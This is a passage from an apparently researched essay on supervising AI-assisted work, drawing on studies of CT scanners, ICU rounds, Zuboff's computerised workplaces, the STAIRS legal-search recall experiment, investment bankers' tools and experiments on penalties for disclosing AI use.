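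The formula also gives every error the same weight, even though a missing rent cap could ruin the client's plans, while an invented study might do little harm if the claim it supports happens to be true.

### The comparison with human specialists

One objection is that managers have always overseen specialists whose tools they could not use. A hospital director can't read a brain scan, and few chief executives could audit their own company's accounts. By this reasoning, the economist should be able to do her job without learning to use a chatbot.

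Ouchi's account suggests how such managers cope. Hospitals can't measure the individual contribution of many of their staff, so they rely on long training that teaches doctors and nurses values as well as skills, and on certification of both. A hospital director mostly trusts the radiologist, with good reason, rather than reviewing the radiologist's work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) reviews later information systems research that adds "self" control, in which workers monitor themselves, to Ouchi's list.

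The comparison between the chatbot and the scanner therefore works well if the analyst is a specialist in this sense, who knows how the chatbot fails, has checked its output and will answer for it. But he is a junior employee who may have taught himself to use the chatbot, and he has no certificate showing that he can use it well. According to Williams, the New York State Bar Association's AI committee questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work at all, though it went on to tell lawyers to vet their tools.

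The uniform polish of AI output weakens the comparison further, since managers who can't judge a specialist's methods often go by how well the specialist writes. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the complexity of the prose in papers that scientists had posted online, before peer review, since the start of 2023. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they showed signs of AI assistance. A supervisor who takes sophisticated writing as a sign of quality may therefore favor weaker work when AI was used. The data end in June 2024 and show only a correlation, but reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

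The volume of work is a less convincing reason. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Yet developers reversed and later repaired changes at about the same rates as before. Automated review may have caught what human reviewers missed, human review may never have caught much, or some faults may not have surfaced yet. Programmers can also run their code to see whether it works, a test the economist doesn't have for a report, so much of their code belongs in the easier row of Ouchi's table.

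Volume also strains fluent supervisors, so it is more a problem for oversight in general than for the fluency gap. Much of the burden comes from work that looks finished but isn't. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers had received such "workslop" and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

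Unfamiliar errors are a bigger problem for the comparison with managers who can't do a specialist's job. Those managers still learn over the years how specialists go wrong, such as by running late or overlooking the cost, but AI tools can go wrong in ways that people rarely do. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. A tired doctor might forget to record an examination but is unlikely to invent one. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automated checkers on Python code and found that two AI models often made faults in structure and naming that were rare in human code. Many of these faults are harmless, and one of the models had fewer faults in total than the human programmers, but reviewers should look for different faults in AI code than in human code.

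Supervisors with domain expertise still catch some strange errors. For example, any doctor who remembers that a consultation was by phone will see that an AI-written note is wrong if it describes something that could only have happened in person. Their expertise helps less when the error is plausible, such as an invented study with a sensible finding.

The tools also change faster than specialists do. A paper by He and colleagues lists three major model releases in the six months from September 2025 to February 2026. Ouchi warns that clan control copes badly with turnover because trust takes time to build. A hospital director can rely on a radiologist's record over ten years, but an analyst's good record with last year's chatbot may not carry over to its replacement. The economist can still rely on the analyst instead of her own fluency, but she needs some evidence that he understands the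 version he is using now.

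## What happened in hospitals when junior staff understood new machines first?

Two Massachusetts hospitals installed identical CT scanners, which use a computer to combine X-ray readings into cross-sectional pictures of the body. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from such pictures, had authority over the technologists who ran the machines, but some technologists knew CT better than the radiologists. Stephen Barley studied both departments for his dissertation and described them in *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986), under the names Suburban and Urban. According to Talking About Organizations' *Institution and Action*, he began observing months before the scanners arrived and stayed for nearly nine months after they came into use.

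Barley sorted the recurring exchanges between doctors and technologists into "scripts" and tracked the share of operational decisions, meaning choices about how to run a scan, that doctors made over time. Black, Carlile and Repenning give the fullest later analysis in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (2004). They explain that the two jobs had been easy to separate with ordinary X-rays. A technologist could take the standard four images of an arm without knowing how to read them, and the radiologist who read them didn't need to know how they were taken. Early CT had few standard routines, so the person running a scan needed some idea of what the images showed to produce useful ones.

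| Hospital and period | Radiologists with CT experience | Technologists with CT experience | Working pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban, first three weeks | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | Joint problem solving |
| Suburban, from day 21 | 1 of 6 | The same four, after three weeks' practice | Doctors withdrew |
| Urban, first 15 weeks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Doctors ran the scans |
| Urban, from day 105 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4, all trained on the job | Joint problem solving |

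### Suburban

Suburban's first radiologist told the technologists how he wanted a scan done and often explained why, which sometimes led to long conversations about disease. They asked him questions before acting and volunteered reasons for what they had done. This was process review, because he heard how they were making each scan while he could still change it. He made most of the operational decisions at first but gave the technologists more discretion as they proved competent.

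On day 21, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit. When one of them asked an irrelevant question or made a faulty suggestion, the technologists responded by "attempting to teach without appearing to do so". Barley called this *clandestine teaching*. It could rescue the scan and spared the doctor embarrassment, but the doctor's instructions then depended on the quality of the technologist's hints, which are easier to miss than plain corrections.

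In a *role reversal*, the radiologist asked a technologist whether a scan showed disease, and the technologist interpreted it. A doctor who has to ask this can't independently correct the answer. Technologists disliked these exchanges too. One said nervously, "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job." The radiologists also blamed technologists for equipment faults, correcting the wrong thing just as the economist did when she told her analyst to "be more careful".

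The radiologists grew anxious and hostile, and began to stay in their office. The technologists made routine decisions alone, and the radiologists saw only the finished scans. This left the radiologists with output review but no process review, and they were still learning to read this kind of image. Talking About Organizations describes the technologists as practically doing the diagnosis, but in Black and colleagues' account, which quotes Barley's paper at length, the radiologists still made the diagnoses.

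### Urban

Urban hired an experienced CT radiologist from outside and paired him with one of its own radiologists, who had kept up with the research. Its eight technologists were skilled in other kinds of imaging but had never used a body scanner. The radiologists usually gave orders without explaining them, sometimes contradicted their own orders, and often took over the controls. The technologists concluded that the orders were arbitrary and asked for direction at every step. The radiologists thought this meant the technologists weren't trying to learn, and tightened their control.

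After four weeks the radiologists tried to end this dependence by staying in their office. The technologists had seen no pattern in the radiologists' orders, so they kept interrupting them to ask what to do, and the radiologists answered with derision. Two weeks later the radiologists came back and resumed running the scans. They knew the machine better than any other supervisors in the two hospitals, and they could certainly direct and correct their staff. But they had to do much of the work themselves, and their staff learned little from them.

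On day 105, Urban transferred out the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent, and radiologists new to CT began to rotate through. Nearly the same change had driven doctors and technologists apart at Suburban, but at Urban they started to consult each other. The new radiologists asked technologists for technical advice, and each side gave and took direction. Technologists made a noticeable share of the operational decisions for the first time, while doctors stayed in the room.

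Barley called Suburban "decentralised" and Urban more "centralised" because doctors at Urban kept more of the decisions. Black and colleagues point out that this scale doesn't capture a difference that matters for supervision. Technologists can make many decisions with a doctor beside them who is learning from the images, or alone because the doctor has left.

They explain the divergence by arguing that Urban's technologists had been kept from learning much about reading scans, so they posed little threat to the newcomers. At Suburban, three weeks of good teaching had given the technologists just enough diagnostic knowledge to embarrass a doctor. This is plausible, but two hospitals are too few to establish it, especially since Urban removed half its technologists on the same day. Barley's data also don't cover the quality of the diagnoses, so nobody knows which department caught more mistakes.

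### A model of learning by doing

Black and colleagues turned this explanation into a simulation. They first considered only *operating knowledge*, the share of scanning procedures that a group knows how to perform. Call the doctors' share D and the technologists' share T, each between 0 and 1. Technologists perform every procedure they know. Doctors perform those that they know and the technologists don't. The two groups divide the procedures that neither knows yet, and the doctors' portion of these, N, grows with their lead in knowledge:

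N = D² / (D² + T²)

Technologists' share of decisions = T + (1 − N) × (1 − D) × (1 − T)

Doctors make the remaining decisions. Each group then learns at a speed proportional to the gap between its share of the decisions and the share of procedures it already knows. As a result, the group that knows more gets more of the unfamiliar work, learns from it, and then gets still more.

A small difference in initial knowledge can therefore have a large effect. Working from Barley's descriptions, the modellers set the doctors' initial knowledge at 50% in both hospitals, and the technologists' at 30% in Suburban and 10% in Urban. With those values, the equations give technologists 39% of decisions at Suburban, 9 points above their knowledge level, and just under 12% at Urban, less than 2 points above theirs. Suburban's technologists therefore start out learning more than five times as fast. Over the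 simulated nine months, they come to dominate the scanning, while Urban's technologists make little progress until the staff change.

The second version of the model adds *diagnostic knowledge*, the ability to interpret the scans. Both groups gain it only when a doctor takes part in the scanning. If technologists come to know things about diagnosis that the doctors don't, role reversals become a threat and the doctors' participation drops steeply. The doctors then stop learning, so the threat persists, and the model reproduces the withdrawal at Suburban.

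Black and colleagues then varied how much each group knew at the start. The table shows practical knowledge after nine simulated months, as a percentage of the maximum. Their measure combines the technologists' ability to run the scanner with the doctors' ability to read its images.

| Starting CT expertise | Technologists low | Technologists medium | Technologists high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors low** | 99% | 55% | 75% |
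| **Doctors medium** | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| **Doctors high** | 55% | 81% | 96% |

In the model, departments do best when doctors and technologists start with about the same expertise. Two groups of novices reach 99%, while expert doctors with novice technologists reach 55%. The modellers conclude that a hospital gains the benefits of a new machine fastest when expertise is balanced across the two groups, and that adding expertise to only one group can do harm.

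The table shows what follows from the modellers' assumptions, which they drew from the same two hospitals that the model is meant to explain. Some of those assumptions are severe. Technologists get no practice at procedures that only the doctors know, so the model leaves out senior doctors who hand over the controls in order to teach. It also leaves out what doctors learn from courses and conferences, which the modellers considered too slow to matter within nine months. A department of novices may end up knowing nearly everything, but its staff would be scanning real patients while they learned, and the score doesn't account for what happens during that time.

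The idea that supervisors who withdraw miss the learning they need to become involved again is more convincing than any particular percentage. It also suggests letting both groups practise where mistakes do little harm. Black and colleagues cite work on less-invasive heart surgery, where training surgeons, nurses and technicians as a team in simulations helped most.

### Electronic records on intensive care rounds

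Electronic health records later moved some hospital decisions from doctors to nurses and other staff as well. In *Information processing, mutual understanding, and organization design in healthcare*, Joseph, Wilson and colleagues studied a large American hospital system that introduced the records in stages. They found a larger shift where team members understood one another, their shared procedures and the clinical problem. At Suburban, by contrast, decisions moved to junior staff because the doctors understood too little, so a shift alone doesn't show whether supervision has got better or worse.

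On daily rounds in intensive care, a senior doctor can come to depend on what juniors retrieve from a computer. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* describes morning rounds at which attending physicians mostly listened to residents, who read from sheets prepared from the record. Attendings asked to see chest images on a portable computer, but the teams otherwise made limited use of the record during the discussion.

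Artis, Gold and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University measured how much information gets lost this way. For *Accuracy of Laboratory Data Communication on ICU Daily Rounds*, they recorded rounds in one intensive care unit and compared what people said with what the patients' records contained at that moment. Presenters left out or misreported 38.9% of the laboratory results audited, and the team on the round detected 7.8% of these problems.

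*EHR solutions for accurate reporting of data on interprofessional ICU rounds* (Gold, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, larger audit of 157 presentations and 6,055 items of all kinds. Trainees left out 42.4% of the items, and the rest of the team supplied only 4.1%. Many omissions were probably harmless, since a patient in intensive care generates well over a thousand data points a day and nobody should read them all aloud. But trainees also left out important items. Two ventilator readings are central to the survival of patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, and trainees gave them less than half the time.

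The team tried to fix this with a note template that automatically copied in the most at-risk items from the record. Notes made with it covered 91% of the audited types of data, compared with 51% for other notes, but the trainees mentioned little more of the data aloud. In the earlier audit, they had mentioned about half of the items filled in by software alone, and almost 95% of those they had at least partly typed or written themselves. People may write down what they already intend to say, so the second figure doesn't prove that writing helps. Still, a complete document was poor evidence that the person presenting it had absorbed it, which is also a reason for caution when a junior presents an AI-drafted report.

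The audits didn't test whether attendings could use the record themselves, and presumably most could. But even a fluent supervisor who listens to a summary is limited by what it includes. Gold and colleagues therefore built a mobile cart with workstations for the attending, the presenter and the person entering orders, plus a shared display that could show any of the three. Fifteen teams used versions of it in simulated rounds. In the later sessions, eye tracking showed that attendings switched their gaze between their two screens about 100 times on average. The pandemic postponed the final tests, so there is no evidence yet that the cart helps attendings catch more omissions.

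### From scanners to chatbots

Suburban's radiologists were fairly comfortable leaving the controls to the technologists. They withdrew because the technologists were correcting how they read the scans, which was the radiologists' own expertise. A law partner may similarly not mind that an associate is better with a chatbot, but mind a lot when the associate uses it to correct her on a point of law. Chatbots make this more likely than scanners did, because they supply arguments and diagnoses as well as raw material. If she responds by asking only for finished drafts, she loses her best chance to learn how the associate works with the tool. None of the hospital studies tested this in an office, but it is a reason to watch for supervisors who stop asking questions.

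Urban's experience suggests that fluent supervisors can make their staff dependent on them. A partner who knows the tool well and rewrites every prompt herself may get good memos, but her associates could end up waiting for orders, as the technologists there did. It would take little effort for her to give reasons for her changes, as Suburban's first radiologist did.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A radiologist could walk into the scanner room to see how technologists ran a scan, whereas an associate's session with a chatbot is private unless he saves it. The scanner also stayed the same throughout Barley's study, and Black and colleagues left forgetting and obsolescence out of their model because the study was short. AI tools change faster. Each release may narrow an associate's lead over his supervisor, partly by making some of what he knows out of date.

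The radiologist could also check the work more independently than the partner can. A technologist's choices could make a scan less useful, but the scan was still a picture of the patient, and the radiologist could read it without accepting anyone's interpretation. A chatbot's memo is already an interpretation, so the partner has to go back to the cases to check it independently.

Even so, the radiologists' independence had limits. Despite years of medical training, those new to CT initially knew less about the images than the experienced technologists did, which made them less able to use their medical expertise. A partner reviewing AI-assisted memos doesn't face quite the same problem, since a chatbot writes in the ordinary prose of her profession. But she may also learn less from reviewing. Radiologists gained skill with CT by taking part in scans and seeing how the images came out, while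 a partner can read 50 memos and learn nothing about invented cases if nobody looks up the citations.

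## What happened in offices, banks and law firms when work moved onto computers?

Operators in pulp mills used to judge the pulp partly by its feel and smell. After the mills computerised their controls, operators read numbers from a screen in a control room. Shoshana Zuboff, then at Harvard Business School, studied such changes at eight organisations for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Three of the eight made pulp or paper, and most of the others were service or financial firms, according to Kirkus Reviews.

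### Operators, clerks and their managers

Zuboff argued that a computer automates a task and also records it as data that people can study. She called this second effect "informating". Unlike a valve turned by hand, a computer-controlled valve can leave a record of every adjustment.

The operators distrusted these data at first. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes one who thought the biggest problem was knowing what a number on the screen meant. Operators had to learn to reason from abstract figures, an ability Zuboff called "intellective skill". Once they could connect the numbers to events in the plant, many began using them to study trends and underlying causes, which they couldn't have seen or touched even in the old mill.

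Operators who understood the data could ask questions that their managers couldn't answer. This unsettled the managers, whose authority rested partly on knowing more than their staff. At one site, managers took over a cost-tracking system that operators had been running. An operator explained that job security was a bigger problem for the managers, who had no union and needed something to show for themselves.

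Zuboff describes how this can become a vicious circle, in which managers limit what workers may decide because they don't trust them to be smart enough, and workers withdraw because they have so little to decide. She traced one plant's disappointing performance to what she called "sins of omission". The operators made few outright mistakes, but they had stopped exploring the data and looking for improvements. A manager who reviewed the record of their actions would have found little to correct, because the record would not show improvements that nobody had tried.

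Clerks' work, by contrast, came to need less knowledge and judgement, even though computers raised productivity in the offices Zuboff studied, by 105% in one case. The work demanded constant concentration, and some clerks felt anxious about pressing the key that completed a transaction. Zuboff blames managers and designers, who had chosen to automate the work and made little use of the new information the computers produced. The same technology could therefore make junior staff more or less knowledgeable, depending on how managers introduced it.

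Some experienced staff lost a way of checking work when it moved onto computers. A banking professional told Zuboff that the old banker was "a bloodhound" who "sniffs out deviations", and that nobody could sniff the new technology. The banker's cues aren't specified in the quotation, but on paper they might have been a crossed-out figure or unfamiliar handwriting. Bankers who relied on such cues knew as much about banking after the change, but they had less evidence to apply that knowledge to. Chatbot prose removes similar cues because it is uniformly polished.

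### Monitoring what managers could count

The records also gave managers a new way to watch workers. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, noted in 1987 that computers could continuously collect information about work performance. Zuboff thought managers were most likely to use this when they felt they were losing authority.

She found that it often left them knowing less about the work. "The system can't give you the heartbeat of the plant," one person told her. Foremen who had what looked like black-and-white facts on a screen talked to their workers less and were less inclined to ask why a worker had done something. Some foremen altered the figures because they didn't trust their own managers to interpret them correctly. Those managers often had reason to suspect the figures but treated them as accurate because they wanted certainty.

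Some workers treated the monitoring as a challenge and looked for ways around it, while a few preferred it to having a foreman nearby. Workers who could see the same data as their managers could use it to defend themselves in a dispute. So the harm depended partly on who had access to the records and how managers used them.

A manager who can't judge AI-assisted work may be tempted in the same way to rely on what is easy to count, such as how often an analyst opens a chatbot or how many reports he finishes in a week. The manager can't tell from either count whether the analyst checked the sources, and an analyst who knows about the counting can easily raise both numbers.

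Zuboff observed and interviewed people at sites that were computerizing, but she didn't measure how many errors managers caught before and after. Her book is therefore better evidence of how computers can weaken supervision than of how often they do. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles citing the book in nine leading information-systems journals from 1988 to 2011. He found that 153 mentioned it only in passing, and he remarks that nobody had tested its theory.

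### The STAIRS experiment

One study of lawyers did measure what supervisors missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested IBM's search software STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. STAIRS could find every document that contained a given word or combination of words.

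The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew the case and were experienced with STAIRS, turned each request into a search, ran it and sent the lawyer copies of what they found. The lawyer rated every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied. The lawyers had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case.

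Blair and Maron then calculated two measures for 40 of the requests, and used the other 11 to check their methods.

Precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved

Recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Precision was easy to calculate from the lawyers' ratings. Recall was much harder, because it depends on how many relevant documents the searches missed. For most requests less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a precise estimate would have required a very large random sample of the whole collection. Blair and Maron instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that their own searches hadn't retrieved them. The unsampled parts could contain more relevant documents, so the resulting figures are upper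 limits on recall.

On average, 79% of the documents retrieved were relevant (precision), but the searches found only about 20% of the relevant documents, or less (recall). The lawyers believed they had found at least 75%, which only one of the 40 searches did. In the search with the lowest recall, every document the lawyer received was relevant, but these made up at most 2.8% of the relevant documents in the collection.

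### Why reading the results didn't help

The lawyers were good at judging the documents they saw. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them they were repeats, their ratings were almost perfectly consistent. But reading the retrieved documents, however carefully, could not show them how many relevant ones the search had missed. The invented example below compares a poor search with an excellent one.

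| | Poor search | Excellent search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the collection | 100 | 100 |
| Documents retrieved | 25 | 125 |
| Relevant documents among those retrieved | 20 | 100 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |

In both cases, four out of five documents on the lawyer's desk are useful. The second pile is larger, but the lawyer can't learn anything from its size without already knowing how large it should be. A reader can look up a false citation but has nothing to look up when a document is missing.

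Blair and Maron looked for evidence that the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall by examining the searches that the lawyers had accepted without revision. Average precision in these searches was 85.4%, somewhat above the overall figure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lawyers may have had no reason to doubt a system that kept producing useful documents.

Recall was low because people describe the same thing in many ways. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names. Other documents called it an "event", an "incident" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. People involved in the accident, and perhaps to blame for it, tended to use the vaguer words, so the search was prone to miss documents by the people whose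 accounts might matter most.

For one request, the researchers spent more than 40 hours looking for other names for a device called "trap correction". They found four, including "Roman circle method" and "air truck", and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the original search had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

The usual remedy for having too many results made recall worse. A search for one common word could return over 10,000 documents, so the paralegals required further words to appear as well. Blair and Maron show the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose that a searcher thinks of a certain word with probability 0.6, and that a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For a second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If all four are independent, the chance that the searcher requires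 both words and that a given relevant document contains both is:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five required words and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the chance of retrieving a relevant document falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The true chance would usually be higher, because a document that mentions one of the words is often more likely to mention another. Still, each added word makes the pile easier to read and removes some relevant documents without the lawyer seeing the loss.

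### Would a more fluent lawyer have done better?

Blair and Maron tested whether the problem was that the lawyers did not use the software themselves. They chose five requests at random and had a lawyer rerun the searches at the terminal.

| Request | Recall when a lawyer searched | Recall when a paralegal searched | Lawyer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.4% | 4.2% | 22.2 points higher |
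| 5 | 25.3% | 18.9% | 6.4 points higher |
| 4 | 7.4% | 4.1% | 3.3 points higher |
| 1 | 6.6% | 7.2% | 0.6 points lower |
| 2 | 10.3% | 19.4% | 9.1 points lower |
| **Average** | **15.2%** | **10.7%** | **4.5 points higher** |

The lawyer did better on three requests and worse on two, and the difference in averages was not statistically significant. Five requests are too few to rule out a real benefit. But even the lawyer's best result was barely a third of the 75% target, so using the tool directly didn't solve the problem.

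The paralegals could operate STAIRS well, but they were no more suspicious of its results than the lawyers were. Tool fluency as defined earlier includes knowing how a tool fails, and nobody on the defence team seems to have known how STAIRS failed. This would have been hard to learn. Earlier published tests had found that this kind of search worked well, but they used fewer than 760 documents, and recall tends to fall as a collection grows. IBM sold STAIRS as a system that needed no sophisticated training. The experiment that exposed the problem took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, and Blair and Maron thought they might still have found less than half of the missing documents.

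The study covers one lawsuit and two lawyers, and the 20% figure reflects the software and search methods of the time. But the lawyers noticed nothing because they saw only what the software had selected, and any supervisor in that position faces the same problem, whatever the tool.

Lawyers now often use software that learns from their decisions. A lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant, so nobody has to guess every word a document might use for "accident". American courts began to approve this method, known as technology-assisted review, in 2012. Review teams also commonly have someone read a random sample of the documents that the software rejected. This sample may matter more to a supervisor than the better ranking, because a supervisor can't tell from the ranking alone which relevant documents were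 placed too low.

### Investment bankers and their algorithms

In the STAIRS case, the missing material was still in the collection. Investment bankers use tools that can affect an analysis through assumptions inside the calculation, which are harder to find. Anthony (2018) points out in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* that such tools increasingly contain assumptions that workers would once have made themselves. The bankers also cannot check the result against a physical object, as a mill operator can by looking at the pulp.

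*When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports two years of observation in four groups at an investment bank. All four had ways to confirm that a financial analysis was trustworthy, but they divided the work differently.

In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the analytical tools, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Anthony calls this *partitioning*. Both juniors and seniors in these groups routinely "black boxed" the algorithms, trusting them without understanding how they worked. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Anthony calls this *co-construction*. Bankers in these groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect the results.

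Suppose a tool values a company by looking at five similar ones and comparing their prices with their annual profits. The five sell for 8, 9, 9, 10 and 24 times their profits. If the tool uses the average, 12, it values a company with a profit of £10 million at £120 million. If it uses the middle value, 9, the valuation is £90 million. A senior banker who sees only "£120 million" may find it plausible and go on to discuss what it means for the client. The arithmetic is correct, and the banker cannot tell from that figure that one unusual company has added £30 million.

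A junior who only runs the tool has little reason to notice either. If the senior asks the junior to explain why the company is worth 12 times its profit when most of its peers sell for 10 or less, one of them will probably look at how the tool combined the numbers, which doesn't require being able to program it.

Anthony found that black boxing affected the bankers' analyses and held back juniors' development of expertise, which had consequences for their careers. It could also cause problems for later supervision, since juniors with little practice interpreting analyses may eventually become the seniors who do all the interpreting.

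Unlike the CT technologists at Suburban, the juniors in the partitioned groups understood their tools no better than their seniors did. Junior bankers ran the algorithm every day without understanding it. In a group like this, a senior who doesn't understand the tool can't make up for that by relying on a junior.

Evidence from four groups in one bank isn't enough to show that sharing the work produces understanding. Senior bankers who already understood the algorithms may have been more willing to discuss them with juniors, or the groups may have worked on different kinds of deal. But the study found that people can check an analysis regularly without understanding the calculation, so a supervisor who hears that an analysis has passed its checks should ask what errors those checks could have caught.

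### What each supervisor could not see

All three groups of supervisors had plenty to look at, and what they needed was somewhere else.

| Supervisor | What they saw | What they didn't see | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foremen and managers (Zuboff) | Counts and records of activity | Why workers acted as they did, and improvements nobody tried | Conversations with the workers |
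| Defence lawyers (Blair and Maron) | The documents retrieved | About 80% of the relevant documents | A sample of the documents not retrieved |
| Senior bankers in partitioned groups (Anthony) | The finished analysis | Assumptions inside the algorithm | Going through the reasoning with juniors, or rerunning the tool with another assumption |

The foremen had the easiest remedy because they could have kept talking to their workers as they had before the monitoring began. Talking could also have helped the senior bankers, but only if someone in the conversation was willing to find out what the algorithm did. The lawyers' output was hard to measure, in Ouchi's terms, though they thought they were measuring it whenever they read a batch of documents.

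The lawyers' remedy, sampling the unread documents, required the least knowledge of the tool. Suppose that 800 of the 40,000 documents were relevant to a request, and that a search returned 200 documents, of which 160 were relevant. That leaves 640 relevant documents among the 39,800 unread, so a random sample of 500 of these would contain about eight relevant ones. If the search had found 75% of the relevant documents with similar precision, the sample would contain only two or three. A lawyer who found eight would have good reason to order more searching, and would need only legal knowledge to make that judgement.

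Checking a sample of 500 documents would mean reading about 4,400 pages for a single request, because documents in the collection averaged nearly nine pages. Sampling also works poorly for rare material. If only 50 documents were relevant and the search found ten, a sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none of the other 40. The defence team also had no obvious reason to think of sampling. Knowing that searches can miss most of the relevant documents would have helped the lawyers more than skill at using the terminal.

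Sampling carries over well to some AI-assisted work. If an associate has a chatbot summarise 2,000 emails, the partner can pick 50 at random, read them, and check whether the summary leaves out anything important in them. Sampling doesn't carry over to a report based on open-ended research, because there is no fixed collection to sample from.

In that case a second, independent search can give a rough idea of what is missing. Suppose that two people each find 20 relevant studies, and that four studies appear on both lists. The second person has found four of the first person's 20, or a fifth. If that is also the second person's success rate for relevant studies in general, then there are about 100 of them:

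Estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = (20 × 20) ÷ 4 = 100

Together the two have found 36 studies, so about 64 are probably still missing. The estimate is too low if both people tend to find the same easy studies and miss the same obscure ones. Two analysts who put similar questions to the same chatbot could produce nearly identical lists, and a supervisor who didn't know how the lists were made might conclude that little was missing.

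## How do managers judge people whose work was made with AI?

People who don't use AI tend to think less of colleagues who do, even when the work is identical. This matters for oversight because a supervisor often can't tell how an employee made something unless the employee says so, and employees have less reason to say so if they lose respect for it. Most of the evidence comes from engineers judging a stranger's code or from online participants playing managers, so it is a better guide to first impressions than to how a boss treats someone she has known for years.

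### The competence penalty experiment

*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,026 engineers at one technology company. Each engineer evaluated the same Python code, supposedly written by another engineer. The researchers varied only whether the supposed author had used AI and whether the author was a man or a woman.

In *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), reviewers rated programmers as less competent when they used AI, with an average of 6.18 on an 11-point scale compared with 6.80 without AI. The code itself received average ratings of 6.90 with AI and 7.02 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

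The size of the penalty depended heavily on who was judging whom. The effect size in the table is the fall in ratings divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they were spread.

| Who judged whom | Fall in competence rating when the author used AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, all authors | 0.62 points | 0.31 |
| All reviewers, male author | 0.41 points | 0.21 |
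| All reviewers, female author | 0.83 points | 0.42 |
| Reviewers who had adopted the company's AI tool | About 0.04 points | 0.02 |
| Reviewers who had not adopted it | 0.90 points | 0.46 |
| Male non-adopters, female author | 1.79 points | 0.89 |

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the adopters' effect size, and the fall in points is calculated from it. The effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Gai told HR Reporter (*'Competence penalty'*) that senior male engineers who had not adopted AI imposed the penalty most often. She also said that men who used AI kept the same rating, which doesn't fit the reported fall of 0.41.

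Reviewers also rated women lower than men overall. Assuming the groups were of equal size, women who wrote the code without AI got about 6.6, the same as men who used it. Reviewers credited women who used AI with 35% of the work on average, compared with 40% for men who used it. Adjusting for this difference in credit did not remove the gender difference in competence ratings.

Part of the penalty might be reasonable. Code written with help is weaker evidence of what its author can do alone, so a careful reviewer might lower their estimate of the author's skill without thinking less of the code. But this doesn't explain why the penalty was twice as large for women, or why reviewers who had adopted the tool imposed almost none. Those reviewers may have known that using the tool well takes some skill.

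The engineers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tool. Using it may have made them fairer to other users, or those who already looked down on AI users may have avoided it. Either way, the reviewers who had not used the tool were the ones who marked its users down.

A supervisor could have this bias in judging people and still be good at finding errors. The researchers did not measure how many errors anyone found. The code ratings don't measure this either, since a reviewer can call a program "good" after missing a bug in it.

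### Hiring choices and the manager's own AI use

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found a similar penalty outside programming. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four experiments. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the other groups. The comparison with coworker help shows that participants were not simply marking people down for getting help.

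Another experiment tested whether such views affect decisions. First, 801 people completed a visual task and said how often they used AI. Then 1,718 other people played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

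Experience with AI doesn't necessarily make a manager neutral. A manager who uses AI often might give too much credit to an employee who does the same and check that employee's work less closely, though the experiment didn't test this.

The penalty also depended on the kind of task. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, and participants considered AI users slightly better suited to it. Reif notes that the evaluators knew nothing else about the people they judged, and that the effect may be weaker where a manager already knows that someone works hard.

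### Loss of trust after disclosure

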